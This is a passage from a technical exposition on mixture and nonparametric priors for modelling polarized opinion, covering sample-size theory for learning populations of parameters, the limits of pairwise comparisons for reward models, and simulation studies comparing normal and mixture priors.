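Mixtures are called soft because they give each person a probability of belonging to each group. Hard clustering assigns each person entirely to the nearest group. It assumes that the groups are real and that membership is obvious, so it makes errors when the groups overlap. In Robbins's problem with an even split, averaging the readings on each side of zero puts the centers at −1.17 and +1.17, which exaggerates the distance between the groups. If everyone's true value is zero and all the variation is noise, the same procedure still finds two groups, at −0.80 and +0.80. A soft mixture given the noise level and enough data would put both centers at zero.

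Soft mixtures assume instead that people vary around a few typical profiles, so they work poorly for people who combine views in unusual ways. Suppose one camp is centered at +2 on two issues and the other at −2 on both, with the same spread and noise as before. A woman gives ten answers on each issue, averaging +2 on the first and −1.5 on the second. The mixture gives her an 85 percent chance of belonging to the positive camp and estimates her position on the second issue as +0.77, even though her answers on that issue were clearly negative. A separate mixture for the second issue would have put her at −1.87, but separate priors can't use someone's view on one issue to predict their view on another, which is often the reason for having a joint prior. Wider components would improve her estimate, as would a third component if enough people share her combination of views.

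Small groups are also easy to miss. Miller and Harrison note that their model's prior favors clusters of roughly similar size, so it tends to give very small ones low probability. Even when a prior includes a small group, it takes strong evidence to assign anyone to it. If 2 percent of people form a moderate group at zero, between camps of 49 percent each, a person whose ten answers average exactly zero has only about a 10 percent chance of belonging to the moderate group.

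Mixture models can also produce small components too readily. Pearce and Erosheva fitted their model to a panel of 17 reviewers judging 25 grant proposals and found two classes, one of which contained a single reviewer. That reviewer was also one of two whose ratings and rankings seriously contradicted each other. The class may reflect a distinct view of good research or only one person's erratic answers.

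With a nonparametric prior, the analyst doesn't have to choose a shape or a number of components. Koenker and Gu lay a grid of a few hundred possible positions along the line and find the weights that make everyone's answers most probable. The problem has a single best solution, so an optimizer can't get stuck at a local one. But expectation-maximization can be very slow here. In a test with 200 readings and 300 grid points, a modern optimizer took about a second, while expectation-maximization had not reached the same accuracy after ten minutes and 100,000 rounds.

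The solution puts almost all the weight on a handful of points, even when the true distribution is smooth. In one simulation by Koenker and Gu, 800 of 1,000 people had a true value of zero and the other 200 were spread in a bell curve around 2. The estimate had a large point near 0, a smaller one near 2 and a very small one at about 4.5. Such points need not correspond to distinct groups. For example, a set of 320 experiments recorded how often a thumbtack landed point up in nine flicks. The experiments used 16 tacks of varying shapes, two people and ten surfaces, yet the fitted prior had just three points. Koenker and Gu say that an estimate like this is a terrible picture of a smooth curve but an excellent tool for calculating posterior means.

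The grid also limits the method to one or two dimensions. Koenker and Gu use a 60-by-60 grid, or 3,600 points, for a problem with two unknowns per person. A profile of ten issues at the same resolution would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ points.

When there are many issues, a model can instead give each person a continuous position on one or two axes, such as permissive to restrictive, and learn from everybody's answers how each question relates to those axes. This works well when opinion is a real continuum, because nobody has to belong to a group, but it assumes that views line up along the axes. On a single axis, someone with strong permissive views on half the questions and strong restrictive views on the rest lands in the middle, next to people who are lukewarm about everything. Political scientists disagree about how many apparent moderates hold such mixed views. The model also needs a prior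 over positions on the axis. The common choice is a bell curve, which again assumes that most people are near the middle, even when opinion is polarized. A mixture can replace the bell curve, and some reward models for AI assistants do much the same thing with neural networks.

### What to do with a two-peaked posterior

If a person's answers leave two possibilities open, a system with a suitable prior can keep both. It stores a weight, a center and a spread for each component, and updates all three after each new answer. To make a prediction, it can draw a position at random from the posterior, work out what someone with that position would do, and repeat many times. Koenker and Gu forecast people's earnings this way, using each person's first nine years to draw possible values for the level and volatility of later income. For someone who might belong to either camp, the same procedure gives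 two clusters of predictions with few in between.

A system can also withhold recommendations when it is unsure. Sørensen and colleagues illustrate this with 60 people who compared pairs of beach photographs. For each of the first five, the software listed the beaches with more than a 90 percent chance of being in that person's top three. One person's list was empty. That is reasonable for a recommendation service, since any suggestions it sent her would have been little better than guesses.

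Often the best response is to ask another question, and a mixture helps to choose it. The useful question is the one to which the components predict the most different answers. Suppose two camps are equally likely for a given user, and members of one would say yes to a question with probability a and members of the other with probability b. After hearing the answer, the system will pick the right camp with probability

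$$\frac{1 + |a - b|}{2}$$

Suppose a user is equally likely to belong to either of two camps. If 90 percent of one camp and 80 percent of the other would say yes to a question, her answer raises the chance of picking her camp correctly only from 50 to 55 percent. If the figures are 90 and 10 percent, the chance rises to 90 percent. The question whose answer is hardest to predict may not help identify her camp. When both camps are split 50/50, the system can't predict her answer, and the answer gives no information about her camp.

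The sushi clusters show the same thing in real data. Fatty tuna comes first in four of the five groups that Sørensen and colleagues found, so learning that someone loves it barely helps identify their group. Sea urchin comes second in two groups and last in the other three. Averaging the five groups equally would put it around seventh, a rank it holds in none of them. Pearce and Erosheva report that its ratings peak at both the best and the worst score. One question about sea urchin would separate these groups better than several about tuna.

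When the system already leans toward one camp, a question must divide the camps more strongly to improve its guess. Suppose the system gives a user a 70 percent chance of being in the positive camp, and 70 percent of that camp and 30 percent of the other would answer yes to a question. A yes would raise the probability to 84 percent, and a no would lower it to 50. Neither answer makes the other camp more likely, so the system's chance of choosing correctly stays at 70 percent. If 90 percent of the positive camp and 10 percent of the other would answer yes, a no would make the other camp more likely, and the system's overall chance of choosing correctly would rise to 90 percent.

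## How many people and how many answers a mixture prior needs

To choose a good question, a system must learn from earlier users how each camp would answer it. It learns the mixture prior from N people who each give t answers, then uses a new person's own answers to place her among the camps. A service with millions of users may still have only two or three answers from each, and adding more users doesn't fully make up for having so few answers per person.

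### Learning a population from short records

The learning problem comes from psychological testing, where F. M. Lord asked in the 1960s how much a short test given to many people reveals about the spread of ability among them. For opinions, the equivalent of ability is θ, a person's probability of saying yes. Each of N people gives t answers, and the system uses the number of yes answers from each person to estimate the distribution of θ across the population. It can sometimes estimate this distribution well even when it can't estimate θ precisely for any single person.

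*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an example with coins that works equally well with people. Suppose everyone answers two questions, and a quarter say yes twice, a quarter say no twice and half give one of each. The average θ must be about 0.5. If people differed much from one another, more of them would have given the same answer twice, so nearly everyone's θ must be close to 0.5. Even someone who said yes twice therefore probably has a θ close to 0.5. If everyone's θ were instead either 0.9 or 0.1, 82 percent of people would give the same answer both times.

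This literature measures error with the earth mover's distance. If the true distribution and the estimate are two piles of earth, it is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, illustrate it with a population in which everyone is at 0.5. An estimate that puts everyone at 0.45 has an error of 0.05, while one that puts half the people at 0 and half at 1 has an error of 0.5. The measure suits polarized questions because the error grows in proportion to how far the estimate misplaces people. Mistaking equal camps at 0.1 and 0.9 for a single group at 0.5 gives an error of 0.4.

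The obvious estimate is a histogram of each person's share of yeses. Its error is of order 1/√t, where t is the number of answers per person. Adding people makes the histogram smoother but doesn't remove the noise in each person's share. If everyone has the same probability θ = 0.5 of answering yes and gives five answers, the histogram shows a broad spread of opinion, with an error of 0.19, even in an infinite population.

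Maximum likelihood does better. Like the grid method described earlier, it finds the distribution of θ that makes everyone's answers most probable. Vinayak and colleagues prove these rates:

| Answers per person (t) | Error of plain histogram | Error of maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Up to order log N | 1/√t | 1/t |
| From order log N up to order N^(2/9 − ε), for some small ε > 0 | 1/√t | 1/√(t log N) |

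In both rows, no method can beat maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Vinayak and colleagues conjecture that the second row holds for t up to about N^(2/3). If t is much larger than N, the plain histogram is good enough, because each person's own record is accurate and the remaining error is of order 1/√N.

When t is small, doubling the answers per person halves the error, but adding people barely helps once there are enough of them. In the second row, the error depends on N only through log N. Going from a thousand people to a million doubles log N, which cuts the error by about 29 percent, the same reduction as doubling the answers per person.

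These rates describe how error falls but don't give its size for a particular survey. Tian and colleagues prove that the error is at most π/t plus a term that shrinks as N grows. At five answers per person, π/t is 0.63. Guessing 0.5 for everyone is never off by more than 0.5, so the bound is uninformative when t is below seven. Real populations may be much easier to estimate than the worst case, but the theory doesn't give survey designers a sample size to use.

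### Why t answers reveal t moments

Short records reveal only part of the population's distribution of θ, by the same algebra that gives the posterior mean. When each person gives t answers, the share who say yes a given number of times is a combination of averages of powers of θ no higher than t, so the data depend on the population only through the first t moments of θ.

Those moments are easy to estimate. The chance that k given answers are all yes is θ to the power k, so the system can estimate the kth moment by finding the share of each person's groups of k answers that are all yes, then averaging those shares over people. Someone with three yeses in five answers has ten pairs of answers, three of them both yes, and so contributes 0.3 to the average for the second moment. With a million people and five answers each, Tian and colleagues' bound puts the estimates of all five moments within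 0.004 of their true values with 95 percent probability.

Turning moments into a distribution is the hard part, because small errors in the high moments can change the shape a lot. With N people and t answers per person, the guarantee for moment matching includes a term that grows roughly like 3^t/√N, so keeping that term constant takes about nine times as many people for each extra answer per person. This is why moment matching breaks down once t is much above log N, while maximum likelihood continues to work.

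With t answers per person, surveying more people never reveals the moments after the t-th. For example, take two populations from the earlier yes-or-no example. In one, half the people have a θ of 0.9 and half have 0.1. In the other, 36 percent have a θ of 0.5, and the rest are split evenly between always saying yes and always saying no. The first three moments are identical, so three answers per person give the same results in both populations: 36.5 percent of people say yes all three times, 13.5 percent say yes exactly twice, and the same percentages say no three times and twice. Even a survey of everyone in the world, with three answers each, couldn't distinguish a population with nobody in the middle from one with more than a third of people there.

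With a fourth answer from each person, 200 people are usually enough to tell the two populations apart. In the two-camp population, about 10 of the 200 (4.9 percent) would give two yeses and two noes, compared with about 27 (13.5 percent) in the other.

The confusion matters because the posterior mean after t answers depends on the prior's first t + 1 moments. Suppose the prior comes from three-answer records and a new person says yes twice and no once. If the population has two camps, the best estimate of her θ is 0.82. If it has the undecided middle, she must belong to it, since everyone else always gives the same answer, and the best estimate is 0.5. Guessing 0.66 would limit the error in either case. Averaged over everyone, this compromise adds only about 0.007 to the squared error, because most people's answers are unanimous. But nearly all of the added error falls on people with mixed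 answers, whose estimates depend on whether the undecided middle exists.

The system can use n answers from a new person without guessing a missing moment only if at least some earlier users gave n + 1 answers.

Assuming a fixed number of groups avoids part of this problem. If the system assumes exactly two groups, each with a single θ, it has three unknowns (two values of θ and one share). Three answers per person supply three moments, which is just enough. Three groups have five unknowns and need five answers. In the example above, a two-group model fitted to three-answer data would correctly give camps at 0.1 and 0.9 if those were the real camps, but it would give the same camps if the population had an undecided middle, because it allows only two groups. Without such an assumption, many different distributions can fit the counts equally well, as Vinayak and colleagues note.

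A developer who can collect 12,000 answers should get several from each person, because one answer from each of 12,000 people would reveal only the average. Three answers from each of 4,000 people would support a two-group model, and ten from each of 1,200 would also allow a check on whether two groups are enough.

The number of people still matters for measuring each camp's size. If the camps' yes-rates are known to be 0.9 and 0.1, one answer from each of a thousand people is enough to estimate each camp's share with a standard error of 2 percentage points. With known rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the standard error is 8 points, and reducing it to 2 would take 16 times as many people. Estimating the rates from the same data would take still more people, and mixtures fitted to small samples have other problems.

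### Smooth populations and unequal records

The worst cases in this theory include populations concentrated at a few exact values of θ. Real camps have some spread, and that makes a better rate possible. Lee and Kennedy (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters*, assume that the population curve is smooth, to a degree s, and ask how accurately anyone can estimate its height at a single point. For a polarized question the natural point is the middle, since a low height there is what separates two camps from one. They find three regimes for the best achievable error, up to constants:

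- When t is at most log N, the error is t^(−s), and no number of additional people reduces it.
- When t is between log N and N^(2/(2s+1)), the error is [t(1 + log(N/t^(s+1/2)))]^(−s/2), so both people and answers help.
- When t is larger than that, the error is N^(−s/(2s+1)), the same as if the system could see everyone's θ directly.

For a million people and s = 2, which roughly means that the slope of the curve can't change too abruptly, the boundaries fall at about 14 and 250 answers per person. These boundaries ignore constants, so they are only rough. Most records of people's values are probably in the lowest regime, where the number of answers per person limits accuracy. There, doubling that number cuts the error by a factor of four if s = 2, but only two if s = 1.

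These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they describe error in the curve's height at a point, while the earlier ones describe error in earth mover's distance. They also assume the curve is smooth, which can't be fully checked from the data when t is small. If the camps are very tight, the curve has sharp spikes, and a method that assumes smoothness may blur them together.

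Lee and Kennedy also cover people who give different numbers of answers, as users of any service normally do. They show that the best achievable error depends on how many answers each person gave, through the effective number of people available at each power of θ. The average number of answers can therefore mislead. Suppose 900,000 users gave two answers each and 1,000 gave twenty. The average is just over two, but the second group's answers still carry information about the first twenty moments. All the information about the third and higher moments comes from those 1,000 people, which is a problem if heavy users differ from the rest.

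### Many different questions

So far each person has had one θ for a whole topic. A profile of someone's values covers many topics, and it would help to know which views go together. *Sample complexity of population recovery* (Polyanskiy, Suresh and Wu, 2017) studies a poll with d yes-or-no questions. The aim is to estimate how common each of the 2^d possible sets of views is, to within some error δ.

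If people skip questions at random, the number of people needed hardly depends on d but depends heavily on the share of questions they skip. When they skip at most half, about 1/δ² people are enough to estimate how common a given set of views is with an error of δ, or 400 people for an error of 0.05. When they skip three-quarters, Polyanskiy and colleagues can guarantee that error only with about 1/δ⁶ people, or 64 million. Their lower bound at that error is far smaller, so the number actually needed could be much lower.

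False answers are worse than missing ones because, if each answer has some fixed chance of being the opposite of the person's real view, the number of people needed grows faster than any fixed power of d. Earlier researchers avoided this by assuming that the population holds only a limited number of distinct sets of views, and Polyanskiy and colleagues conclude that this assumption is essential. This is a strong argument for mixture priors. A model with a few typical profiles may be wrong about people who combine views in unusual ways, but without some such restriction, a long and noisy questionnaire would need too many people to be practical.

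### What pairwise comparisons cannot reveal

A reward model can learn from a million pairwise choices with no record of who made each one, but some information about the population is then permanently lost.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this for a simple model in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. A person's score for a response is a weighted sum of the response's known features, with weights β that differ from person to person. Infinitely many users each make one comparison, choosing according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If half of them have weights β and the other half have weights −β, every pair of responses splits 50/50, as the single pair did in the earlier reward-model example. This holds for every β, so even comparisons of many different pairs can't reveal how far apart the two groups are, or whether there are two groups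 at all.

The cancellation affects any part of a population that splits evenly between opposite weights, so the win rates show some trace of a lopsided population but none of an evenly polarized one.

Asking people to pick their favorite of three responses solves the problem. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012), which guarantees that one such choice per user identifies the distribution of β, given infinitely many users, enough variety in the features of the responses and some milder technical conditions. To see why, suppose three responses sit at −1, 0 and +1 on a line from restrictive to permissive, and a person's score for each response is β times its position.

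| Population | Pick the more permissive of any two replies | Pick the middle reply of three | Pick the same side in two comparisons of neighboring replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at β = 3, half at β = −3 | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| Half at β = 1, half at β = −1 | 50% | 24% | 61% |
| Everyone at β = 0 | 50% | 33% | 50% |

People with strong views on either side avoid the middle reply, so its share shows how strong the views are.

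Another solution, shown in the last column, is to record two comparisons from the same person. The paper's abstract says binary comparisons are insufficient for any finite amount of data per user, but the proof covers only one comparison per user. The paper's own method for finding groups of users pools each person's comparisons, so it relies on knowing who made them. Storing an anonymous user number with each choice may be easier than changing the question format.

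Even then, forcing a choice can create apparent disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a split in the data reflects lasting differences between people, people who would have answered "neither" if they could, or both. The indifferent population in the bottom row of the table would be an example of the second case.

In a related theorem, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that no algorithm, including one that trains a pooled reward model, can recover the average score for every mixed population if it doesn't know who made each choice. This holds even with only two annotators, two responses and data that give the exact win rate. For any such algorithm, there is some pair of annotators for whom its output is arbitrarily far from their average score, even after the best possible constant shift.

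The theorem holds because making a strong preference even stronger barely changes the win rate. A person who favors A by 7 points picks it 99.9 percent of the time, and a person who favors it by 14 points picks it almost every time. Suppose two of three annotators favor A by 1.4 points and the third favors B by 6.9. A wins 53 percent of comparisons, but B's average score is 1.4 points higher. If all three instead favored A by 0.135 points, A would win just as often, but A would have the higher average score.

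*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) credits the same impossibility to Procaccia and colleagues and to earlier work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. The standard method recovers the order of the responses by average win rate rather than an average of people's values. This resembles the Borda count, a points-based voting rule, and may be a reasonable way to settle a disagreement.

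Procaccia and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't contradict earlier positive results, which require enough different responses to compare. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for every population, but success is still possible under extra assumptions, such as a small number of groups.

### Placing a new person

Once the system has a prior, it needs answers from each new user. Suppose two camps are the same size. Members of one say yes to each question with probability p, while members of the other say yes with probability 1 − p. The system has the correct value of p, and answers are independent once the camp is fixed. The user answers one question at a time until one camp has a posterior probability of at least 95 percent.

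Each yes multiplies the odds in favor of the yes camp by p/(1 − p), and each no divides them by the same amount, so the odds depend only on the lead, which is the difference between the number of yeses and noes. A probability of 95 percent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the system stops at the first lead L for which (p/(1 − p))^L is at least 19. With p = 0.9, a lead of 1 gives odds of 9 to 1, and a lead of 2 gives 81 to 1.

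The average number of answers follows from a short argument. Each answer moves the lead toward the person's true camp by 2p − 1 on average. If c is the probability that the system is right when it stops, the final lead is L in the right direction with probability c and L in the wrong direction otherwise, or L(2c − 1) on average. Dividing the total distance by the average step gives

$$\text{average number of answers} = \frac{L(2c-1)}{2p-1}$$

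| Chance of a yes in each camp | Lead needed | Confidence on stopping | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2 | 98.8% | 2.4 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 8 | 96.2% | 37.0 |

The top row is easy to check by hand. Two answers agree 82 percent of the time, and the questioning then ends. If they disagree, the lead returns to zero and the system starts again, so the average number of answers needed is 2/0.82, or about 2.4. Confidence on stopping exceeds 95 percent because the lead can only change in whole steps.

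Some users would have to answer far more questions than the average. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, about one in seven would need more than 60. Stopping early for people whose answers are clear still takes far fewer questions on average than a questionnaire of fixed length, which would need 3, about 15 and about 65 questions in the three cases to place 95 percent of people correctly.

When the camps are unequal in size, members of the smaller one have to answer more questions and are misplaced more often. Suppose the camps hold 80 and 20 percent of the population and the rates are 0.7 and 0.3. The system needs a lead of 2 to place someone in the larger camp and a lead of 6 to place someone in the smaller one. Members of the larger camp answer 4.9 questions on average, and the system misplaces 0.5 percent of them. Members of the smaller camp answer 11.3 on average, and the system misplaces 18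 percent. The overall error rate is 4 percent, so the stated 95 percent confidence is correct on average but too high for the smaller camp.

Mistakes in learning the prior carry over into placement. If the real rates are 0.7 and 0.3 but the system has estimated them as 0.9 and 0.1, it stops at a lead of 2 and reports 98.8 percent confidence, when the correct figure is 84 percent.

### Correlated and badly chosen questions

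The counts above assume that each answer adds new evidence. Suppose instead that every second question rewords the one before, and people always answer the two alike. A system that accounts for this needs twice as many answers, about 19 instead of 9 in the middle case. Otherwise, it will stop at the same lead as before with half the evidence, and report 97 percent confidence when the correct figure is again 84.

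Differences within a camp also make a person's answers correlated, and asking more questions may not fix that. Suppose the yes camp's average rate of 0.7 comes from two equal groups, one that says yes 90 percent of the time and one that says yes 50 percent of the time, and the no camp is its mirror image. The 50 percent members of both camps answer in the same way, so these questions cannot be used to identify their camp, however many are asked. If the system ignores this and stops at a lead of 4, it will misplace half of the 50 percent members, or a quarter of the whole population, although its calculated error rate is about 3 percent. It needs questions that the 50 percent members of the two camps answer differently.

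For pairwise comparisons, the number needed to place a person in a camp depends on how differently the camps score the two responses. If one camp scores the permissive reply 2 points higher and the other scores it 2 points lower, placing a person takes 2.5 comparisons on average. A gap of 1 point each way takes 5.9, and half a point takes 22. Careless answering has the same effect as a smaller gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes models that multiply each person's score differences by a reliability factor. Halving that factor reduces a gap of 2 points each way to 1 point each way.

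Liu and colleagues also give a formula for how much information a comparison gives a reward model. A comparison is most informative when the two responses differ a lot in their features and the outcome is not close to certain. If nearly everyone would pick the same response, the answer adds almost no information. This formula applies to refining a single set of weights. A question can still be ideal for telling two camps apart when each camp's answer is nearly certain, provided the two answers differ.

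Identifying a person's camp takes more answers when both camps lean the same way on the questions. If 90 percent of one camp and 80 percent of the other say yes, as in the earlier example, reaching 95 percent confidence takes at least about 65 answers on average, compared with 2.4 when the figures are 90 and 10.

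## Simulation studies of a bell-shaped prior on a two-peaked population

The earlier comparisons between a normal prior and a mixture took the camps' centers, spreads and sizes as given. A real system has to learn them from the same short records it uses to place people, and it may learn them badly. Statisticians study this problem by simulating a population whose hidden values they know. They generate noisy answers from it, fit both kinds of prior to the answers alone, and measure how far each set of estimates is from the true values.

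In this literature, a person's hidden value is a "random effect", each person is a "cluster" of observations, and the "cluster size" is the number of answers that person gave. A "misspecified" model assumes the wrong shape for the population.

### What a fitted mixture gains

Vu and colleagues simulated two populations. In the two-peaked one, half the people belong to a camp centered at −1.77 (standard deviation 0.59) and half to one centered at +1.77 (standard deviation 1.18). In the skewed one, 90 percent of people are in a tight group just below the average and the other 10 percent are scattered well above it.

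The simulations calculate the probability of a yes answer with the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the sum of the person's value and a term for the question that ranges from −5 to +5. When the question's term is 0, a person at the center of one camp says yes 15 percent of the time, and a person at the center of the other says yes 85 percent of the time. When it is +5, the figures are 96 and 99.9 percent, so the answer does little to distinguish the camps.

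The simulation study generated 100 datasets for each combination of number of people and number of answers, fitted a normal prior and a two-component mixture to each dataset, and averaged the squared errors over everyone.

| Population and type of answer | People | Answers each | Error, normal prior | Error, fitted mixture | Change with mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-peaked, yes or no | 200 | 20 | 0.506 | 0.439 | −13% |
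| Two-peaked, yes or no | 200 | 80 | 0.146 | 0.129 | −12% |
| Two-peaked, counts | 100 | 5 | 0.354 | 0.210 | −41% |
| Two-peaked, counts | 100 | 40 | 0.100 | 0.084 | −16% |
| Two-peaked, graded | 100 | 5 | 0.223 | 0.202 | −10% |
| Two-peaked, graded | 100 | 40 | 0.068 | 0.067 | −1% |
| Skewed, yes or no | 100 | 20 | 0.362 | 0.429 | +18% |
| Skewed, yes or no | 200 | 20 | 0.374 | 0.364 | −3% |
| Skewed, yes or no | 200 | 40 | 0.226 | 0.116 | −49% |

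The mixture's advantage with yes-or-no answers is modest, mainly because the camps are wide. Averaged over the questions, one of these answers provides about as much information as a graded answer with a noise variance of 10. At that noise level, even knowing the mixture exactly would reduce the error after 20 answers by only about 16 percent. Learning the mixture from 200 people therefore shrinks that reduction by only a few percentage points.

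The gain is much larger with five counts per person. Vu and colleagues found a considerable improvement around the center of the lower camp and a much smaller one around the center of the upper camp. In the count model, someone at the center of the lower camp produces a total of about 1.5 events over five observations, compared with about 50 for someone at the center of the upper camp. It is hard to infer a person's exact position from a total of one or two, so the prior has a lot of influence on the estimate.

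The supplement to the preprint by Vu and colleagues shows that the gain is small with graded answers. The noise variance there is only 1, so five answers are enough to place most people well. Some of the remaining error comes from estimating the population average, because the model measures each person's value relative to it. With 100 people and a population variance of 4, this adds about 0.04 to the error whichever prior is used, more than half of the total error at 40 answers.

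The mixture did worse than the normal prior in only one setting in the published tables, the skewed population with 20 yes-or-no answers per person. Its error was 18 percent higher with 100 people, and the two were about equal with 200. Vu and colleagues suggest that mixtures are hard to estimate from yes-or-no data, so errors in the fitted prior cancel the benefit of its shape. That seems plausible, since the smaller group would contain only about ten of the 100 people. With 40 answers per person, the mixture cut the error by about a third with 100 people and by half with 200.

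The mixture thus gained more on the skewed population than on the two-peaked one, at least with enough yes-or-no answers, because nine-tenths of the skewed population is in one very tight group. How tightly people cluster can therefore matter more than how many peaks there are. A mixture can pull estimates for people in the tight group strongly toward its center, while a single bell curve has to be wide enough to cover the scattered tenth as well.

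### Error averaged over everyone and error for one kind of person

An average over everyone can hide large differences between people, so Vu and colleagues calculated the average error for each person separately. They kept one set of 400 people fixed and generated 100 datasets of 40 yes-or-no answers from each person. Under the normal prior, the error was smallest for people near the overall average and grew toward the edges of the population. Under the mixture prior, the error had two low points, one at the center of each component.

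The normal prior's pattern follows from the shrinkage formula. The gap between the two priors can be large for people at the edges. Vu and colleagues report that in the skewed population, with five graded answers per person, the normal prior's error in the upper tail reached three to four times the mixture's.

A mixture isn't better for everyone, however. The earlier graded example, with camps at −2 and +2 and a noise variance of 9, shows the trade-off after ten answers:

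| True position | Expected squared error, normal prior | Expected squared error, correct mixture |
|---|---|---|
| +2, the center of a camp | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 0, between the camps | 0.61 | 1.9 |

For someone who really is at zero, the estimate is three times worse under the correct mixture prior than under the bell-shaped one, because the mixture pulls it toward one peak or the other. This barely affects the average error, because the simulated population has hardly anyone near zero. But if a real population has more people in the middle than the fitted mixture allows for, much of the error will be in their estimates.

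Vu and colleagues fitted both priors to real hourly wage data from 888 people in an American survey, each with between 1 and 13 wage reports. The mixture lowered the estimated average error by only about 4 percent, from 0.0112 to 0.0108. The improvement was concentrated around the main group and among high earners, whom the analysis was meant to identify.

Systems that report their uncertainty have the same problem. A 95 percent prediction interval is meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. If its width is based on the average error, it can do so overall and still miss much more often for certain people. In the simulations, this happened in the upper tail of the skewed population under both priors. Intervals based on the error at a person's exact position had close to 95 percent coverage, even with the normal prior.

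But nobody knows a real person's exact position, so the system has to calculate that error at the estimated position. The normal prior has already pulled an extreme person's estimate toward the center, where the calculated error is lower. This pull makes her estimate too moderate and her reported uncertainty too small. The two kinds of error may also look similar in practice. Ning, Hui and Welsh (2025), in *Inferential procedures for random effects in generalized linear mixed models*, compared three common measures of uncertainty, including the average error and the error for given individuals, and found that the formulas for estimating them are very similar.

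### Why statisticians disagree about the bell curve

Warnings about normal priors go back at least to Verbeke and Lesaffre (1996), in *A linear mixed-effects model with heterogeneity in the random-effects population*. They showed that when the true values come from a mixture, a histogram of the estimates under a normal prior may not reveal it. Ghidey, Lesaffre and Verbeke, in *A note on the evaluation of triple-goal estimates in linear mixed models*, repeated the simulation with two equal groups at −2 and +2, basing the number and timing of the measurements on the weight records of 54 Ethiopian infants. The estimates under a normal prior showed both groups when the noise variance was 0.33 per measurement, but looked like a single bell curve when it was 15.

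This happens because the shrinkage formula moves every average toward the overall mean by the same fraction when all records are equally long, so the histogram of estimates is a narrower copy of the histogram of averages. Two equal bell curves with the same spread merge into one peak unless their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. In the graded example with a noise variance of 9, one or two answers per person would give a single peak even with millions of people. Three answers would give two peaks with a dip of about 3 percent between them, which would be invisible in most samples.

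When records are short or noisy, a single peak in the estimates from a normal prior is therefore only weak evidence for that prior, though two peaks are good evidence against it.

The individual errors are less striking than the missing peaks. Ghidey and colleagues also fitted a mixture, whose squared error was about 7 percent lower than the normal prior's at noise variances of 0.33 and 9, and about 2 percent higher at 16. These differences are small enough to treat with caution, especially because the same note lists two quite different errors, 0.151 and 0.074, for what appears to be the same normal-prior setting.

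Agresti, Caffo and Ohman-Strickland (2004), in *Examples in which misspecification of a random effects distribution reduces efficiency, and possible remedies*, studied a more extreme case, in which everyone has one of two values. Later writers describe the results differently. Vu and colleagues cite the paper for "substantial bias" in individual estimates when the true distribution is a mixture with a large variance. McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), who take the other side of the argument in their review *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, cite it for a "moderate loss of performance" in several cases with only two values.

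McCulloch and Neuhaus argue that worries about the shape of the prior are sometimes valid but often misplaced. They object, among other things, that some researchers always fitted a normal prior in their simulations, changed only the true population, and then blamed the prior for any rise in error. But some populations are harder to estimate even with the correct prior. In a hypothetical example, an estimate has a standard deviation of 1 when the population is normal. For a heavy-tailed population, it is 2 with the correct prior and 2.1 with a normal one. The wrong prior has added 5 percent, but someone who compared only the 2.1 with the 1 would conclude that it had doubled the error. A fair test keeps the population fixed and changes the prior, as Vu and colleagues' does.

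In their own simulation, McCulloch and Neuhaus generated yes-or-no answers from 200 people whose values followed a strongly skewed, heavy-tailed distribution. They gave each person between 2 and 40 answers and repeated each setting 1,000 times. With two answers per person, the normal prior's squared error was about 5 percent higher than that of a prior with the correct shape, and with longer records it was about 20 percent higher. When the rival prior's shape was estimated from the data, the normal prior did better until people had about ten answers each.

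That last result supports using a simple prior when records are very short, and it matches the mixture's failure in the skewed population. But this simulation doesn't cover polarized opinion, because its population has one peak. McCulloch and Neuhaus deliberately chose a population less extreme than one concentrated at two points.

The two sides disagree mainly about how to describe the numbers. In the two-peaked population with 20 yes-or-no answers, the normal prior's error was 15 percent higher than the mixture's, and Vu and colleagues take results like this as a reason for caution. McCulloch and Neuhaus call an increase of up to 20 percent "a high degree of robustness", given how far their population was from a bell curve. Both judgments are about error averaged over everyone, which may be the wrong measure if most of the error falls on one part of the population.

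Vu and colleagues say that the normal prior does most harm when people have given few answers, while McCulloch and Neuhaus find the main exceptions to robustness where people have given many and the population variance is large. Both can be right, because the mixture's advantage first rises and then falls as people give more answers. In the graded example, the correct mixture reduces average squared error by 2 percent after one answer, about 50 percent after 20, about 25 percent after 100 and 3 percent after 1,000.

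When a person has answered only a few questions, there is too little evidence to tell which camp she belongs to, so knowing that the camps exist doesn't help much. Once she has answered many, her own answers determine the estimate under either prior. The prior's shape matters most in between, when her answers identify her camp but not her exact position within it. McCulloch and Neuhaus's simulation covers the range where the benefit of a two-peaked prior grows with more answers. Vu and colleagues' results for counts and graded answers are in the range where it shrinks, and their two-peaked results for yes-or-no answers are near the maximum, where it hardly changes.

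Much of the evidence for robustness also concerns quantities other than the positions of individual respondents. According to McCulloch and Neuhaus, nearly every study finds that the shape of the prior has little influence on the estimated effect of something that varies within a person's record, such as the date of a visit or, in an opinion survey, the wording of a question. An analyst who wants to know how much a new wording shifts answers can usually assume a bell curve safely, but the same model may not place each respondent accurately.

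### What a simulation takes for granted

In every simulation described here, the researchers chose how values were distributed in the population. The results show how much error a normal prior would cause if people's values had that distribution, but opinion surveys are needed to find out whether they do. The researchers also chose the rule that determines how simulated people answer, and fitted models that assume the same rule. Real people may answer carelessly, or their answers may be correlated, in ways that neither prior allows for.

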